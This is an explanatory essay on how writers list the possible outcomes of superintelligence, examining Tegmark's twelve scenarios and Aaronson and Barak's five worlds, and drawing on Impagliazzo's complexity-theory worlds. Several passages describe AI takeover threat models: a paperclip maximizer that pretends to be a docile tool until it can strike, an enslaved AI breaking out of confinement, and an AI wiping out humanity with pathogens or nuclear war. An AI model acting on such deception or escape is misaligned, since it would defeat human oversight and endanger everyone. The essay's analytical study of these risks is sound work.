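# Listing the possible outcomes of superintelligence

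## What it means to list the outcomes of superintelligence

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI, or group of AIs, that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess does not qualify, because chess is one task. A system that only equals good human experts in every field does not qualify either. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, an article from the progressive news outlet Common Dreams, defines the term in much the same way but adds that the AI improves itself. Self-improvement is one way superintelligence might come about, but the first definition does not require it.

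"Superintelligence" has recently also come to mean AI in general. According to the White House, as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Two months later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "SI" should not be autonomous for major military actions, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) makes clear that he meant AI in general. Only the older, narrower meaning matters for the lists of outcomes.

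Governments and laboratories discuss those outcomes because some people in the field now think superintelligence is close. Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) reported in November that experts think it may arrive as soon as 2027. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published at the end of that month, states that the company would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already introduced a bill in Congress to ban superintelligence. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two countries are setting up a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents.

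People who argue about where superintelligence will lead tend to focus on paradise or doom and give little attention to the large, complicated space between them. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) calls this "the half pipe of doom", a phrase borrowed from the biologist Drew Endy. A list of possible outcomes is the simplest way to map the space between these extremes, but it is easy to do badly.

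### Outcomes and pathways

An outcome is the state of the world, at a stated date or in the long run, after somebody has built superintelligence or humanity has ruled it out. A pathway is the course of events that leads to an outcome. Several pathways can lead to the same outcome.

In an interview with the news agency AFP, which appears in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell described two ways an AI out of human control might wipe out humanity. It could use robots to make and spread new pathogens, or it could convince people to start a nuclear war, partly by hacking into the systems that warn of an attack. These routes are very different, but if either kills everyone, the outcome is still human extinction.

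Now suppose that somebody draws up a list with "human extinction" as one entry and "nuclear war started by an AI" as another. A future in which the AI starts the war and nobody survives belongs under both, so the list counts it twice. The mistake does real damage once people attach numbers. Say that a forecaster gives extinction 10% and the AI-started war 4%, and that three of those four points are wars that kill everyone. Adding the two entries gives 14%. The chance that at least one of them happens is 10 + 4 − 3, or 11%. (Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that percentages of doom are "absolutely unscientific" in any case. Perhaps so, but a list that counts a future twice is faulty with or without percentages.)

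The same event can also lead to different outcomes. A nuclear war could leave survivors, who might rebuild under their own government or under the AI's. A reader who finds "nuclear war" on a list of outcomes therefore has to guess what the author thinks happens next.

Lists of pathways are still useful, because preventing extinction requires knowing how it could happen. Guarding laboratories against engineered pathogens, for example, is different work from protecting early-warning systems. But a list of pathways is harder to complete than a list of end states. Russell added that chimpanzees, if asked how humans might wipe them out, would probably not be able to give all the right answers. People are in the same position with a superintelligence, but they could still correctly identify extinction as an outcome without knowing any of the methods.

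### The kinds of future that writers propose

Seven kinds of future come up repeatedly. The arguments for and against each take longer to explain, but a short description is enough to begin with.

*Extinction* means that no humans remain alive. Common Dreams reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%.

In *disempowerment*, humans survive, comfortably or miserably, but have permanently lost the power to decide their future. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was worried about something like this when he wrote in November 2026 that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes his statement at length.

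*Goal capture* is the future in which an AI uses most of the resources it can reach for a goal that people do not value. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only aim is to produce as many paperclips as possible and which treats cities and farmland as raw material. The example is deliberately silly because it illustrates the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any ultimate goal, including goals that look foolish to us. Avin notes that a video game, *Universal Paperclips*, lets the player act out the thought experiment.

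*Departure* is the outcome in which superintelligent AIs leave the Earth, or withdraw from human affairs, and let humans be.

*Good coexistence* covers the futures in which people live alongside superintelligent AIs and are much better off for it. In the version Avin describes, machines guided by human interests solve problems that people have so far been unable to, including clean energy, environmental protection, disease, ageing and death.

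Another outcome is *rule by a few humans through AI*, in which the machines obey and the problem is the people giving the orders. Avin imagines a ruthless few controlling robotic armies that feel no compassion and propaganda tailored to each person. A revolution would have no chance, because these rulers would not depend, as older tyrannies did, on soldiers who could refuse to shoot.

The last possible outcome is that *nobody ever builds superintelligence*, because it proves too hard or because governments forbid it. Sanders plans to reintroduce his ban when the new Congress meets in January 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*. Unlike the other six outcomes, this one leaves nearly everything about the world open. A world without superintelligence could be prosperous and free, or ruined by ordinary human warfare.

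The seven outcomes are defined by different features of the future. Extinction concerns whether anyone is alive, disempowerment and rule by a few concern who makes the decisions, goal capture concerns what the available matter and energy are used for, and departure concerns where the AIs are. One future can therefore easily fit two of them. If the paperclip maximizer uses up the Earth, the result is both goal capture and extinction. If the AIs leave and turn distant stars into something worthless while life on Earth carries on, the result is both goal capture and departure. Anyone who used the list as it stands to count futures would count some of them twice.

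### Partitions and catch-alls

Logic has a few plain words for what a good list needs, and a question about commuting is enough to explain them.

A set of categories is *exhaustive* if every possible case falls under at least one of them, and *mutually exclusive* if no case falls under more than one. A set that is both is a *partition*, in which every case falls under exactly one category. Suppose an employer asks staff how they get to work and offers three boxes: car, train and bicycle. These categories are not exhaustive, because someone who walks has no box to tick. They are not mutually exclusive either, because someone who cycles to the station and takes the train from there ticks two.

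To fix the form, the employer can ask for the means of transport that covers the greatest distance, so that the cyclist who also takes the train has only one answer. If the two distances are equal, the employer needs a rule for ties. The employer can also add a box marked "other" for the walker. "Other" is a *catch-all*, a category that holds whatever the named categories miss.

Adding a catch-all category makes any list exhaustive, and it is accurate, but it gives no information about the cases it covers. On the travel form, "other" includes both the person who walks and the person who comes by ferry, so an employer deciding how many showers to install learns nothing from the total. The form works well enough if one employee in fifty ticks "other", but if half of them do, the three named boxes leave out the main facts about how the staff travel.

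Partitions are also cheap if one does not ask much of them. "By car" and "not by car" is a perfect partition. So is "some humans are alive" and "no humans are alive", and it puts the best world anyone has imagined in the same box as a prison camp that never closes. To get something more useful, one can ask several yes-or-no questions in order:

1. Has anyone built superintelligence? If not, stop.
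2. If so, are any humans alive? If not, stop.
3. If so, do humans still have the power to decide their future?

The three questions sort futures into four categories: no superintelligence, extinction, survival without power and survival with power. If each question has a definite answer, every future falls into exactly one category. But three of the familiar kinds of outcome no longer have their own category. Goal capture is spread over several. Departure probably falls under survival with power, along with good coexistence, though the two worlds would have little in common. Rule by a few humans makes the third question hard to answer, because those few have the power to decide and nearly everyone else has lost it. More questions could be added, but it is doubtful, for reasons beyond these examples, that they would ever produce a fixed set of categories that covers every future and is still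 informative.

### What the author of a list has to decide

Every author of such a list makes at least three choices, often without mentioning them.

Anyone listing the outcomes has to choose a date at which to judge them. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at the AI company Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills all humans over the next decade at more than 10%, Prothom Alo reports. Other writers care about the outcome in a million years. The same course of history can fall under different headings depending on the date. If people lost all power by 2060 and died out by 2300, an author who looks at 2060 would call the outcome disempowerment, while one who looks at the long run would call it extinction.

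The choice of date matters most for the outcome in which nobody builds superintelligence, because a world that will never build it looks the same for a while as one that hasn't built it yet. Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. OpenAI proposes limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, and would raise those limits as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Neither company has promised to stop for good. An author who judges outcomes as of 2030 may have to count a world of delays as one without superintelligence, but the same world may belong under a different outcome by 2050.

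The OpenAI proposal and Wang both treat superintelligence as a matter of degree. Wang, for example, finds it hard to imagine that humans could control a system "1000x smarter" than they are. This makes listing outcomes harder, because a system slightly past the threshold might lead to a quite different world from one vastly beyond it, and a single entry for "superintelligence exists" does not separate the two.

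An author must also decide whether to assume that superintelligence arrives at all. Some lists assume it does, while others include the possibility that it never arrives, so their probabilities can't be compared directly. For example, if a forecaster gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving, and extinction a 20% chance if it does, the overall chance of extinction from superintelligence is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. Two people who share this view could therefore report different numbers, 20% on the first kind of list and 10% on the second.

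A list that assumes superintelligence will arrive can also leave out real dangers. Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist at the University of New Hampshire, says "there is no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger comes from what she calls technofascists. Common Dreams, which quotes her, adds that existing systems for mass surveillance, manipulation and automated warfare already threaten democracy. If that is right, a few people could come to rule through AI that is not superintelligent, and such a list would not include that outcome.

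The last choice is whether the categories describe facts or value. A census could establish whether any humans are alive in 2100, but deciding whether coexistence is good requires a value judgment. So does deciding whether something counts as an existential catastrophe, the usual term for an event that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects for a good future, because somebody has to say which futures are good.

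Two people can agree on every fact about a future and still classify it differently. Avin includes among the hopeful visions a future in which humans merge with superintelligent machines. If everyone did so willingly, and after two centuries nobody with an ordinary human body remained, one reader would call this the best thing that ever happened to humanity and another would call it extinction. More information about that world might not resolve their disagreement. People can disagree about disempowerment in the same way. OpenAI treats the loss of human control as worse than having no superintelligence, but someone who thinks a benevolent machine would govern better than people do could rank the two the other way round. When a list mixes factual and evaluative entries, its headings obscure this kind of disagreement.

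The seven attempts that follow run roughly from the longest list to a single predicted outcome. The physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve scenarios, and the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak describe five worlds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts the long-run paths open to civilization, and Seth Baum and colleagues sort them into four trajectories. Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman describe five ways AI could kill everyone. Another attempt sorts people's views about the future of AI into three doctrines, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect one outcome. A 2020 survey of researchers, discussed after these attempts, measured what such lists miss.

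## Tegmark's twelve scenarios

Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) describes twelve ways the next 10,000 years might go, only some of which involve superintelligence. Tegmark says that the list is not exhaustive and that he chose the scenarios to span the range of possibilities.

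Tegmark uses the scenarios to help readers decide what future they want, not to predict one. He thinks "what will happen?" is the wrong question to ask about AI, because people are building it and can still influence the result. The chapter therefore opens with seven questions for readers to answer with the scenarios' help, including whether there should be superintelligence at all, whether humans or machines should be in control, and whether life should spread into the cosmos.

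SuperSummary's *Chapter 5 Summary & Analysis* and Innovation Vista's summary of the chapter both sort the twelve scenarios into three groups: humans coexist with superintelligence, something prevents superintelligence, or humans go extinct.

### Coexistence

In the *libertarian utopia*, the Earth has machine zones, human-only zones and mixed zones, and the only law is the protection of private property. Superintelligent AIs own most of the machine zones, and nobody else is strong enough to challenge them. The human-only zones exist because groups of humans agreed early on never to sell property there to non-humans. People in these zones live much as they do today, but with little poverty and with cures for most diseases. In the mixed zones, humans live among robots, cyborgs and uploads (people who have moved their minds into computers). Most landowners there have sold a small part of their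 land to the AIs for a permanent income.

Tegmark doubts that this world would come about or last. Most AI researchers expect uploads to be harder to build than superintelligent machines, so the machines may be in charge before any uploads exist. The AIs might merge, or the smartest might take over. Machines that need nothing from humans may also have no reason to keep respecting human property. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has suggested that AIs would respect humans for having created them. Tegmark replies that humans owe their intelligence to their DNA but still use birth control, which stops them from passing that DNA on.

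In the *benevolent dictator* scenario, one AI runs society and everybody knows it. It enforces strict rules, and most people approve. It has divided the Earth into sectors with different ways of life, such as a religious sector and one devoted to knowledge, and people can choose among them. It has ended disease, poverty and crime in every sector. The drawback is that people no longer actively shape their future.

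The *protector god* is an AI that can do practically anything but steps in only where people will still feel that they control their own destiny. It hides so well that many of them doubt it exists. As SuperSummary points out, their freedom is an illusion. Secrecy would probably also lead to preventable deaths, since an AI that wants to stay hidden can hardly cure every cancer overnight.

In the *enslaved god* scenario, humans confine and control a superintelligent AI and make it produce technology and wealth, which they can use well or badly. Tegmark thinks some AI researchers are aiming for this by default. He worries that the AI might break out, and that it would invent less in confinement than if it were free. Enslaving the AI would also be a moral problem, at least if it is conscious.

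The *zookeeper* is an all-powerful AI that keeps some humans around. They have the bare necessities but feel like zoo animals and are unhappy. Innovation Vista counts the zookeeper among the friendly AIs, a more favorable classification than this description supports.

Humans hold power in only one of these five scenarios. The dictator, the protector god and the zookeeper all disempower humanity. The libertarian utopia probably does too, because people keep their land only as long as the AIs let them. The same pattern appears in Globaia's *How It Could Go*, which maps 26 ways humans and AI might coexist and notes that most of them involve giving up control.

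### Prevention

In the *gatekeeper* scenario, someone builds a superintelligent AI whose one goal is to prevent another superintelligence while interfering as little as possible. Helper robots slightly less intelligent than humans are everywhere, cyborgs exist, and people run their own affairs, but the gatekeeper permanently limits technological progress.

The *egalitarian utopia* has no superintelligence. Humans, cyborgs and uploads have abolished property, and everyone receives a guaranteed income. According to Innovation Vista, superintelligence never appears because nobody has an incentive to build it. This is a weak safeguard, since plenty of programmers already write free software without making money from it, and curiosity might be enough to make one of them try to build a superintelligence. SuperSummary calls this world unstable and warns that it may produce one anyway.

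In *1984*, named after George Orwell's novel, a human government watches everybody and permanently bans certain kinds of AI research. In *reversion*, humanity goes back to a society without modern technology, in the style of the Amish, and so loses the means to build advanced AI. Humans stay in charge in both scenarios, although in *1984* that means the people who run the state. People give up their freedom in *1984* and modern medicine in *reversion*.

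### Extinction

In *conquerors*, an AI takes control, decides that humans are a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources, and gets rid of them by a method they don't understand. It could do this without hating them, simply because its goals are very different from theirs, in which case the outcome is goal capture as well as extinction.

Humanity also dies out in *Descendants*, but the AIs kill nobody. Instead, they forbid people to have children. People raise robotic children and come to see them as worthy successors. People can disagree about whether such successors make extinction any less bad. The last humans' pride in them is poor evidence that they do, because the AIs supplied the robotic children and allowed no others.

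*Self-destruction* doesn't require advanced AI. Humanity kills itself off before building superintelligence, perhaps with nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens during a climate crisis. Tegmark calls this omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans, and points to the number of hydrogen bombs that already exist.

The three groups overlap. Self-destruction belongs under prevention as much as under extinction, because humans die out before they build a superintelligence. The gatekeeper could just as well go under coexistence, because it is itself a superintelligence that exists alongside humans.

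Outcomes are also hard to classify because they can change over time. Several of the doubts about these scenarios concern how long they would last, and one that breaks down may turn into another. An enslaved god that escapes, for example, could become a dictator, a zookeeper or a conqueror. Over 10,000 years, a single history might pass through three or four of Tegmark's scenarios, so its classification depends on the date chosen.

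### Counting the combinations

One way to check how much the twelve scenarios cover is to describe them all by the same yes-or-no properties. The grid below uses five. It is reconstructed from the descriptions above, not copied from the table of properties in Tegmark's book. Humans count as in control if any of them are, even a small group. "Open" means the description fits either answer.

| Scenario | Superintelligence exists | Humans exist | Humans in control | Humans safe | Humans happy |
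|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Benevolent dictator | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Protector god | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Zookeeper | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Enslaved god | yes | yes | yes | open | open |
| Gatekeeper | yes | yes | yes | open | open |
| Egalitarian utopia | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 1984 | no | yes | yes | open | no |
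| Reversion | no | yes | yes | open | open |
| Conquerors | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Descendants | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Self-destruction | no | no | no | no | no |

Some of these answers are debatable. For example, people in the libertarian utopia live in peace, but they count as unsafe here because they have no protection if the AIs change their minds.

Five yes-or-no properties give 2⁵, or 32, combinations. Some are contradictory, because if no humans exist, none can be in control, safe or happy. Of the 16 combinations without humans, only two are coherent, one with superintelligence and one without. Adding the 16 combinations with humans gives 18 coherent combinations.

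Eight of Tegmark's scenarios have a definite answer in every column, but they fill only six combinations because two pairs share the same answers. The benevolent dictator and the protector god differ in whether people know about the AI, which is not one of the five properties. Conquerors and descendants differ mainly in how humans disappear, which is more a difference of pathway than of outcome. The other four scenarios have open answers, and if each counts for every combination it fits, they add seven more combinations. The twelve scenarios then cover 13 of the 18.

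That leaves five empty. In one, superintelligence exists and humans survive, but without control, safety or happiness. This could happen if rival superintelligences fought over the Earth for centuries while people hid in what was left of it. In the other four, there is no superintelligence, but humans are still not in control. For example, thousands of AIs, none of them superintelligent, might run the companies, courts and armies, while people had neither the skills nor the legal powers to take those jobs back.

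The twelve scenarios also omit departure, in which the AIs leave and let humans be, but the grid is too coarse to show the omission. In departure, superintelligence exists, humans exist and humans are in control, so it falls into the same combinations as the gatekeeper and the enslaved god, although it has little in common with either. A sixth property, whether the superintelligent AIs have left the Earth, would separate them and double the number of combinations to 64. Of these, 27 are coherent, since AIs that don't exist can't leave, and in nine of the 27 the AIs have left. None of Tegmark's scenarios is among those nine.

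Other writers have also described outcomes close to departure. In *Possible Futures*, Borretti (2026) draws a decision tree with ten endings. One branch leads to an AI that does not share human values but "cares enough to stay out of our way".

Borretti also describes two endings that Tegmark leaves out, in which AI research stalls before it reaches superintelligence. In one, AI still takes over almost all jobs, and in the other it doesn't. Every world without superintelligence on Tegmark's list has undergone some drastic change, such as a police state or the abolition of property, so the list has no future in which ordinary life continues with better software. After the forum user intercst posted a summary of the twelve scenarios in *MIT Professor*, someone replied that the list lacked the most likely outcome, in which AI becomes a valuable tool but never anything like a god. In the grid,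 this future shares its combination with the egalitarian utopia or with reversion, depending on how safe and happy people are. A combination can therefore contain one of Tegmark's scenarios and still lack other important futures.

The choice of five or six properties is arbitrary. Tegmark's seven questions would give 2⁷, or 128, combinations if each had two answers, but some have more. For instance, he asks whether humans should continue to exist, be replaced, become cyborgs or become uploads.

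### Which scenario people prefer

Tegmark wanted people to choose among the scenarios, so the Future of Life Institute put a survey online. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presents the answers of the first 14,866 respondents. They also said whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it, and whether they would want an AI helper to be conscious. According to SuperSummary, their favourite scenario was the egalitarian utopia, a world without superintelligence that might not remain so.

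This is weak evidence about what people in general want. The respondents chose to take part, and people who visit the website of an institute concerned with AI risk, or who have heard of Tegmark's book, may have unusual opinions about AI. A random sample of 14,866 would have a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points, but that figure doesn't cover bias from self-selection, which a larger sample of the same kind of people would not fix. The scenarios' names could also have swayed respondents, since some people will choose an "egalitarian utopia" over a "zookeeper" without reading further.

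A newer survey is a better guide to public opinion, though it covers a different question. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that three-quarters of the 2,000 American adults in a national survey wanted strong regulation of AI development. That view is compatible with several of the twelve scenarios, since a person could support strict rules in the hope of reaching a safe superintelligence later or of never having one.

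### How the list became a count

In May 2026, the American broadcaster Blaze Media published *MIT’s AI future scenarios range from ‘Star Trek’ utopia to human extinction* (2026) on its website. The article says that MIT "has identified 12 possible future outcomes" of AI. The twelve are examples from a book by one MIT professor, Tegmark, who warned that there were others. The article mentions neither him nor his warning. The word "identified" also makes the twelve sound like a research finding, as if someone had searched for all possible futures and found twelve.

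Some of the steps in between are known. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) briefly summarised each scenario on the institute's website when the book came out. It credited Tegmark but left out his remark that the list wasn't exhaustive. On 29 March 2026, a YouTube channel about advanced AI released a video titled "MIT Explains the 12 Possible Endings for AI", according to *Species*, Social Discovery's page of statistics about the channel. A blog post about the video, also titled *MIT Explains the 12 Possible Endings for AI* (Bright Shiny Objects, 2026), followed on 21 April and credited "experts from MIT". The broadcaster's article appeared a month later. Its list may come from the video, but the article names no source except MIT.

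The list's contents had also changed. The article quotes the presenter Pat Gray reading out the twelve outcomes, and only seven of the names match Tegmark's. The others include a "boredom scenario", in which AI does everything so well that people lose their sense of purpose, and an "oops scenario", in which people build something they can't control. Tegmark's enslaved god, reversion and self-destruction scenarios are missing. *1984* remains, but an AI runs the surveillance state, whereas in Tegmark's version humans run it to stop AI.

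Other lists also have twelve entries, but the entries differ. The list that intercst posted ends with "The Choice We Make Right Now", which isn't an outcome. In *Forced AI Future*, Powers reproduces twelve scenarios from Google's Gemini chatbot, including a new global religion that its rulers enforce with AI.

Other lists contain different numbers of outcomes. Globaia lists 26 kinds of coexistence and eight routes to an AI takeover. The forum post *60+ Possible Futures* asks readers to send in whatever is missing, and its author promises to add any distinct future that seems to have at least a 0.01% chance of happening. A Ukrainian news report, РБК-Україна's *95 сценаріїв катастрофи через ШІ* ("95 scenarios of AI catastrophe"), describes a study by Peter Slattery, who works at MIT, and his colleagues. They reviewed 3,184 documents and found 95 scenarios for catastrophe alone, and they say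 that their list is not exhaustive either.

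## Aaronson and Barak's five worlds

In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, the theoretical computer scientists Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin and Boaz Barak of Harvard described five futures in *Five Worlds of AI*. Their list is shorter than Tegmark's but, unlike his, includes futures in which AI becomes only a useful tool. They gave the futures whimsical names and assigned them no probabilities. They hoped that spelling out the assumptions behind each future would help ground the debate about the risks of AI.

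### The worlds and the flowchart

In *AI-Fizzle*, progress in AI stalls fairly soon. AI takes over some jobs and raises productivity but falls well short of what people expected in 2023. Aaronson and Barak compare it to nuclear power, which once seemed to have limitless potential and decades later has realized little of it. If the data and computing power needed to make AI more reliable grow too fast, its cost may leave people the better choice for most jobs. Politics could also hold AI back. Many would argue that nuclear power stalled for political rather than technical reasons.

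In *Futurama*, named after the animated television series, AI changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but no more. It does much of the work of human experts at a small fraction of the cost, and people continue to use it as a tool. They get used to AI proving hard theorems, as they got used to losing to computers at chess. On the whole, AI does a lot of good, especially for the poor.

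*AI-Dystopia* has much the same technology as Futurama, but it changes society for the worse. Governments and companies use AI to watch people, and a tiny elite grows rich while many others lose their jobs. Oppression also becomes easier, because machines replace people who might have refused orders.

In *Singularia*, AIs improve themselves without needing human data or hardware, until they resemble an alien civilization or a new species. Luckily, they behave like benevolent gods and give people unlimited abundance.

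*Paperclipalypse* starts from the same kind of AI, but everyone dies, because the AIs either oppose human existence or are indifferent to it. In the usual telling, the AI is a paperclip maximizer that pretends to be a docile tool until it can strike. (Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in the comments that its goal need be neither simple nor single.)

The post's title image is a flowchart that separates the worlds with three yes-or-no questions. The table below gives the answers that lead to each world.

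| World | Does AI fizzle? | Does civilization recognizably continue? | Is the result good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | yes | – | – |
| Futurama | no | yes | yes |
| AI-Dystopia | no | yes | no |
| Singularia | no | no | yes |
| Paperclipalypse | no | no | no |

One reader thought the chart explained why two groups of people worried about AI can't agree on anything. One group wants Futurama rather than AI-Dystopia, and the other wants Singularia rather than Paperclipalypse. Each group assumes its own answer to the second question.

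Aaronson and Barak write in the original post that they "will not try to be exhaustive" and that humanity might end up in a mixture of the worlds or in none of them. The chart can still look complete, because every question has two possible answers and every path ends in a named world. Aaronson introduced it as "a decision tree of the various possibilities" in a 2024 talk, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*.

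The three questions cover every future if each has a definite answer, but the five worlds don't, because their descriptions contain much more than the answers that lead to them. Three answers of "no" mean only that AI didn't fizzle, that civilization as we know it ended and that the result was bad. The description of Paperclipalypse adds that everyone is dead. A reader called Christopher proposed "Suffocalypse", in which an AI cares enough about people to keep them alive but not enough to treat them well, and might keep them drugged in tiny cages. The chart classifies this world as Paperclipalypse, although the people in it are still alive.

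Another reader, fred, asked about a version of departure in which AI thrives and then leaves for space, but first destroys every computer chip and chip factory, leaving humanity stuck with the technology of 1920. If that still counts as recognizable civilization, the chart leads to AI-Dystopia, even though this world has no AI surveillance and no elite that owns the machines, because the machines have gone.

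The chart also has no further questions after AI has fizzled, so good and terrible worlds can both be classed as AI-Fizzle. In the comments, a reader called Tyson argued that AI was already powerful enough in 2023 to lead to dystopia, even if it never improved. If he was right, a world could have the technology of AI-Fizzle and the politics of AI-Dystopia.

### The model from complexity theory

The five worlds imitate a well-known paper on computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are for computers. In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, Impagliazzo (1995) described five worlds, any of which could have been ours given what was known. Barak has known the paper since at least 2004, when a comment of his prompted the blog post *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2004), which summarizes the paper.

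The paper is about a class of problems called NP, whose solutions are quick to check. For example, checking a completed sudoku takes much less time than filling it in. Nobody knows whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. This question is known as P versus NP. Impagliazzo illustrates the possibilities with a story about Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate his pupil, the young mathematician Gauss. To do so, Grouse has to set a problem that Gauss can't solve and then show the class the answer.

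- In *Algorithmica*, every problem in NP is quick to solve. Grouse can't win, and anyone can break any code.
- In *Heuristica*, hard problems exist but are themselves hard to find. Grouse might need a week to find one that Gauss couldn't solve in a day.
- In *Pessiland*, hard problems are easy to find, but nobody can make one together with its solution. Grouse can stump Gauss, but he can't solve the problem either.
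- In *Minicrypt*, there are one-way functions, which are calculations that are easy to do and hard to undo. Grouse can use them to make hard problems whose answers he knows, so he finally beats Gauss. Two strangers still can't agree on a secret over a public channel.
- In *Cryptomania*, they can. Portela (2016), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, a set of slides on the paper, suggests that this world resembles ours.

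The worlds can't overlap because each is defined by how many of these four statements are true: some NP problems are hard, some are hard on average, one-way functions exist, and strangers can agree on a secret in public. Each statement implies the one before it, so if the third is true, the first two are too. The number of true statements can be anything from zero to four, which gives five cases. Four unrelated statements would give 2⁴, or 16.

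Impagliazzo could therefore write, informally, that his conditions show "these are the only possible worlds". He set aside some complications, such as the possibility that an algorithm is fast for some problem sizes and slow for others, in which case better technology would keep "bouncing us from world to world". Researchers have also since discussed a world called Obfuscatopia. When a reader mentioned it, Aaronson counted it as an extreme form of Cryptomania and added that each world could have any number of subdivisions. The worlds would still form a partition, because dividing them further doesn't make them overlap.

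Mathematical statements like these are true or false everywhere and at all times. As Aaronson and Barak put it, the question is which world we have always lived in without knowing it. The future of AI, however, also depends on discoveries, laws and social choices, which differ from country to country and can change. One government might use AI to cure diseases while its neighbour uses it to spy on everyone, so Futurama and AI-Dystopia could exist at the same time. A Paperclipalypse could also look like Futurama for years while the AIs pretend to be docile. The AI scenarios have no equivalent of Impagliazzo's chain of implications to rule out these cases.

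### Cyborgs and disputed futures

John Preskill, a physicist at Caltech, asked in the comments where to find the world in which we all become cyborgs. Aaronson replied that "Cyborgia" was probably part of Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one considers life as a cyborg to be heaven, hell or neither.

This answer doesn't follow the flowchart. Civilization recognizably continues in AI-Dystopia but not in Singularia, so people who disagreed only about whether they liked being cyborgs would also have to disagree about whether civilization had continued. If they agree that civilization as we know it has ended, those who love the new life are in Singularia and those who hate it are in Paperclipalypse, although nobody has died. If they agree that it has continued, they are in Futurama and AI-Dystopia respectively. Cyborgs can be placed on the flowchart, but only by judging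 what counts as civilization and what counts as good.

A reader called Malcolm S. drew the five worlds on a grid, with the amount of change along one axis and its value along the other. Futurama and AI-Dystopia are moderate changes, one fairly good and one fairly bad. Singularia and Paperclipalypse are large changes, one very good and one very bad. None of the five worlds is a large change whose value is mixed or disputed, and Malcolm S. was coming to think that this was by far the most likely outcome. His example was *The Age of Em*, a book by the economist Robin Hanson about a society of human minds running on computers.

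Aaronson pointed out that the post allows for disagreement, since it mentions that some people could call a future Futurama and others could call the same one AI-Dystopia. Malcolm S. replied, correctly, that this covers only moderate change. The missing case appears in Aaronson's 2024 talk, where he said AI might change human life as much as the last 20,000 years did, in ways that are incredibly good, incredibly bad "or both depending on who you ask".

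Even the line between the two extreme worlds is open to dispute. Another reader, Isaac Grosof, wrote that he cares whether the future contains beings with interesting and joyful lives, human or not. He would therefore count a galaxy full of happy AIs and no people as Singularia, although the post's definitions make it a Paperclipalypse.

### Five clusters or a continuous range

Daniel Paleka, also in the comments, objected to such vivid examples. He argued that each world is the most typical member of a large collection, and that because the examples are so far apart, the collections look well separated too. But two histories that differ in one decision by one person might end in different worlds. Paleka repeated this in a discussion of *Five Worlds of AI by Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak* on the forum LessWrong, and added that the categories offer very little insight for actual work on AI.

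Aaronson seems to accept the first point. He suggested to another reader that the worlds are "just points on a continuum", so that Futurama, pushed far enough, becomes Singularia, and AI-Dystopia becomes Paperclipalypse. But the difference is more than one of degree, because people use AI as a tool in the two moderate worlds, while the AIs act for themselves in the two extreme ones. More surveillance strengthens the elite of AI-Dystopia but doesn't by itself transfer their power to the AIs.

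Dividing a continuous range into categories can work if the boundaries are stated, as they are for income tax brackets. Aaronson and Barak never state how much AI has to achieve to count as more than a fizzle. In the comments, Barak suggested using changes in gross domestic product (GDP) to separate AI-Fizzle, the two moderate worlds and the two extreme ones. He proposed no thresholds, and economic growth wouldn't distinguish Futurama from AI-Dystopia.

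The post draws different conclusions about regulation for different worlds, so Paleka's complaint about its usefulness is too harsh. If AI fizzles, regulation doesn't matter much. If the choice is between Futurama and AI-Dystopia, Aaronson and Barak favour antitrust and open-science rules that stop a few companies or governments from gathering all the power. A reader, Jisk, replied that the same rules would be catastrophic on the way to superintelligence, because they would keep many developers in a close race and leave none of them time for safety. Aaronson agreed that different beliefs about where AI is heading can justify opposite rules, and took this as a reason to regulate slowly and cautiously.

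Their conclusion about Paperclipalypse is weaker. They think that only draconian measures could prevent it and that ordinary regulation would delay it by perhaps a few years, so it might be better to concentrate on the other worlds. A reader called Bruno compared this to telling a dying patient that a few extra years aren't worth having. Three more years for eight billion people would be 24 billion years of life, so even a short delay would matter a great deal.

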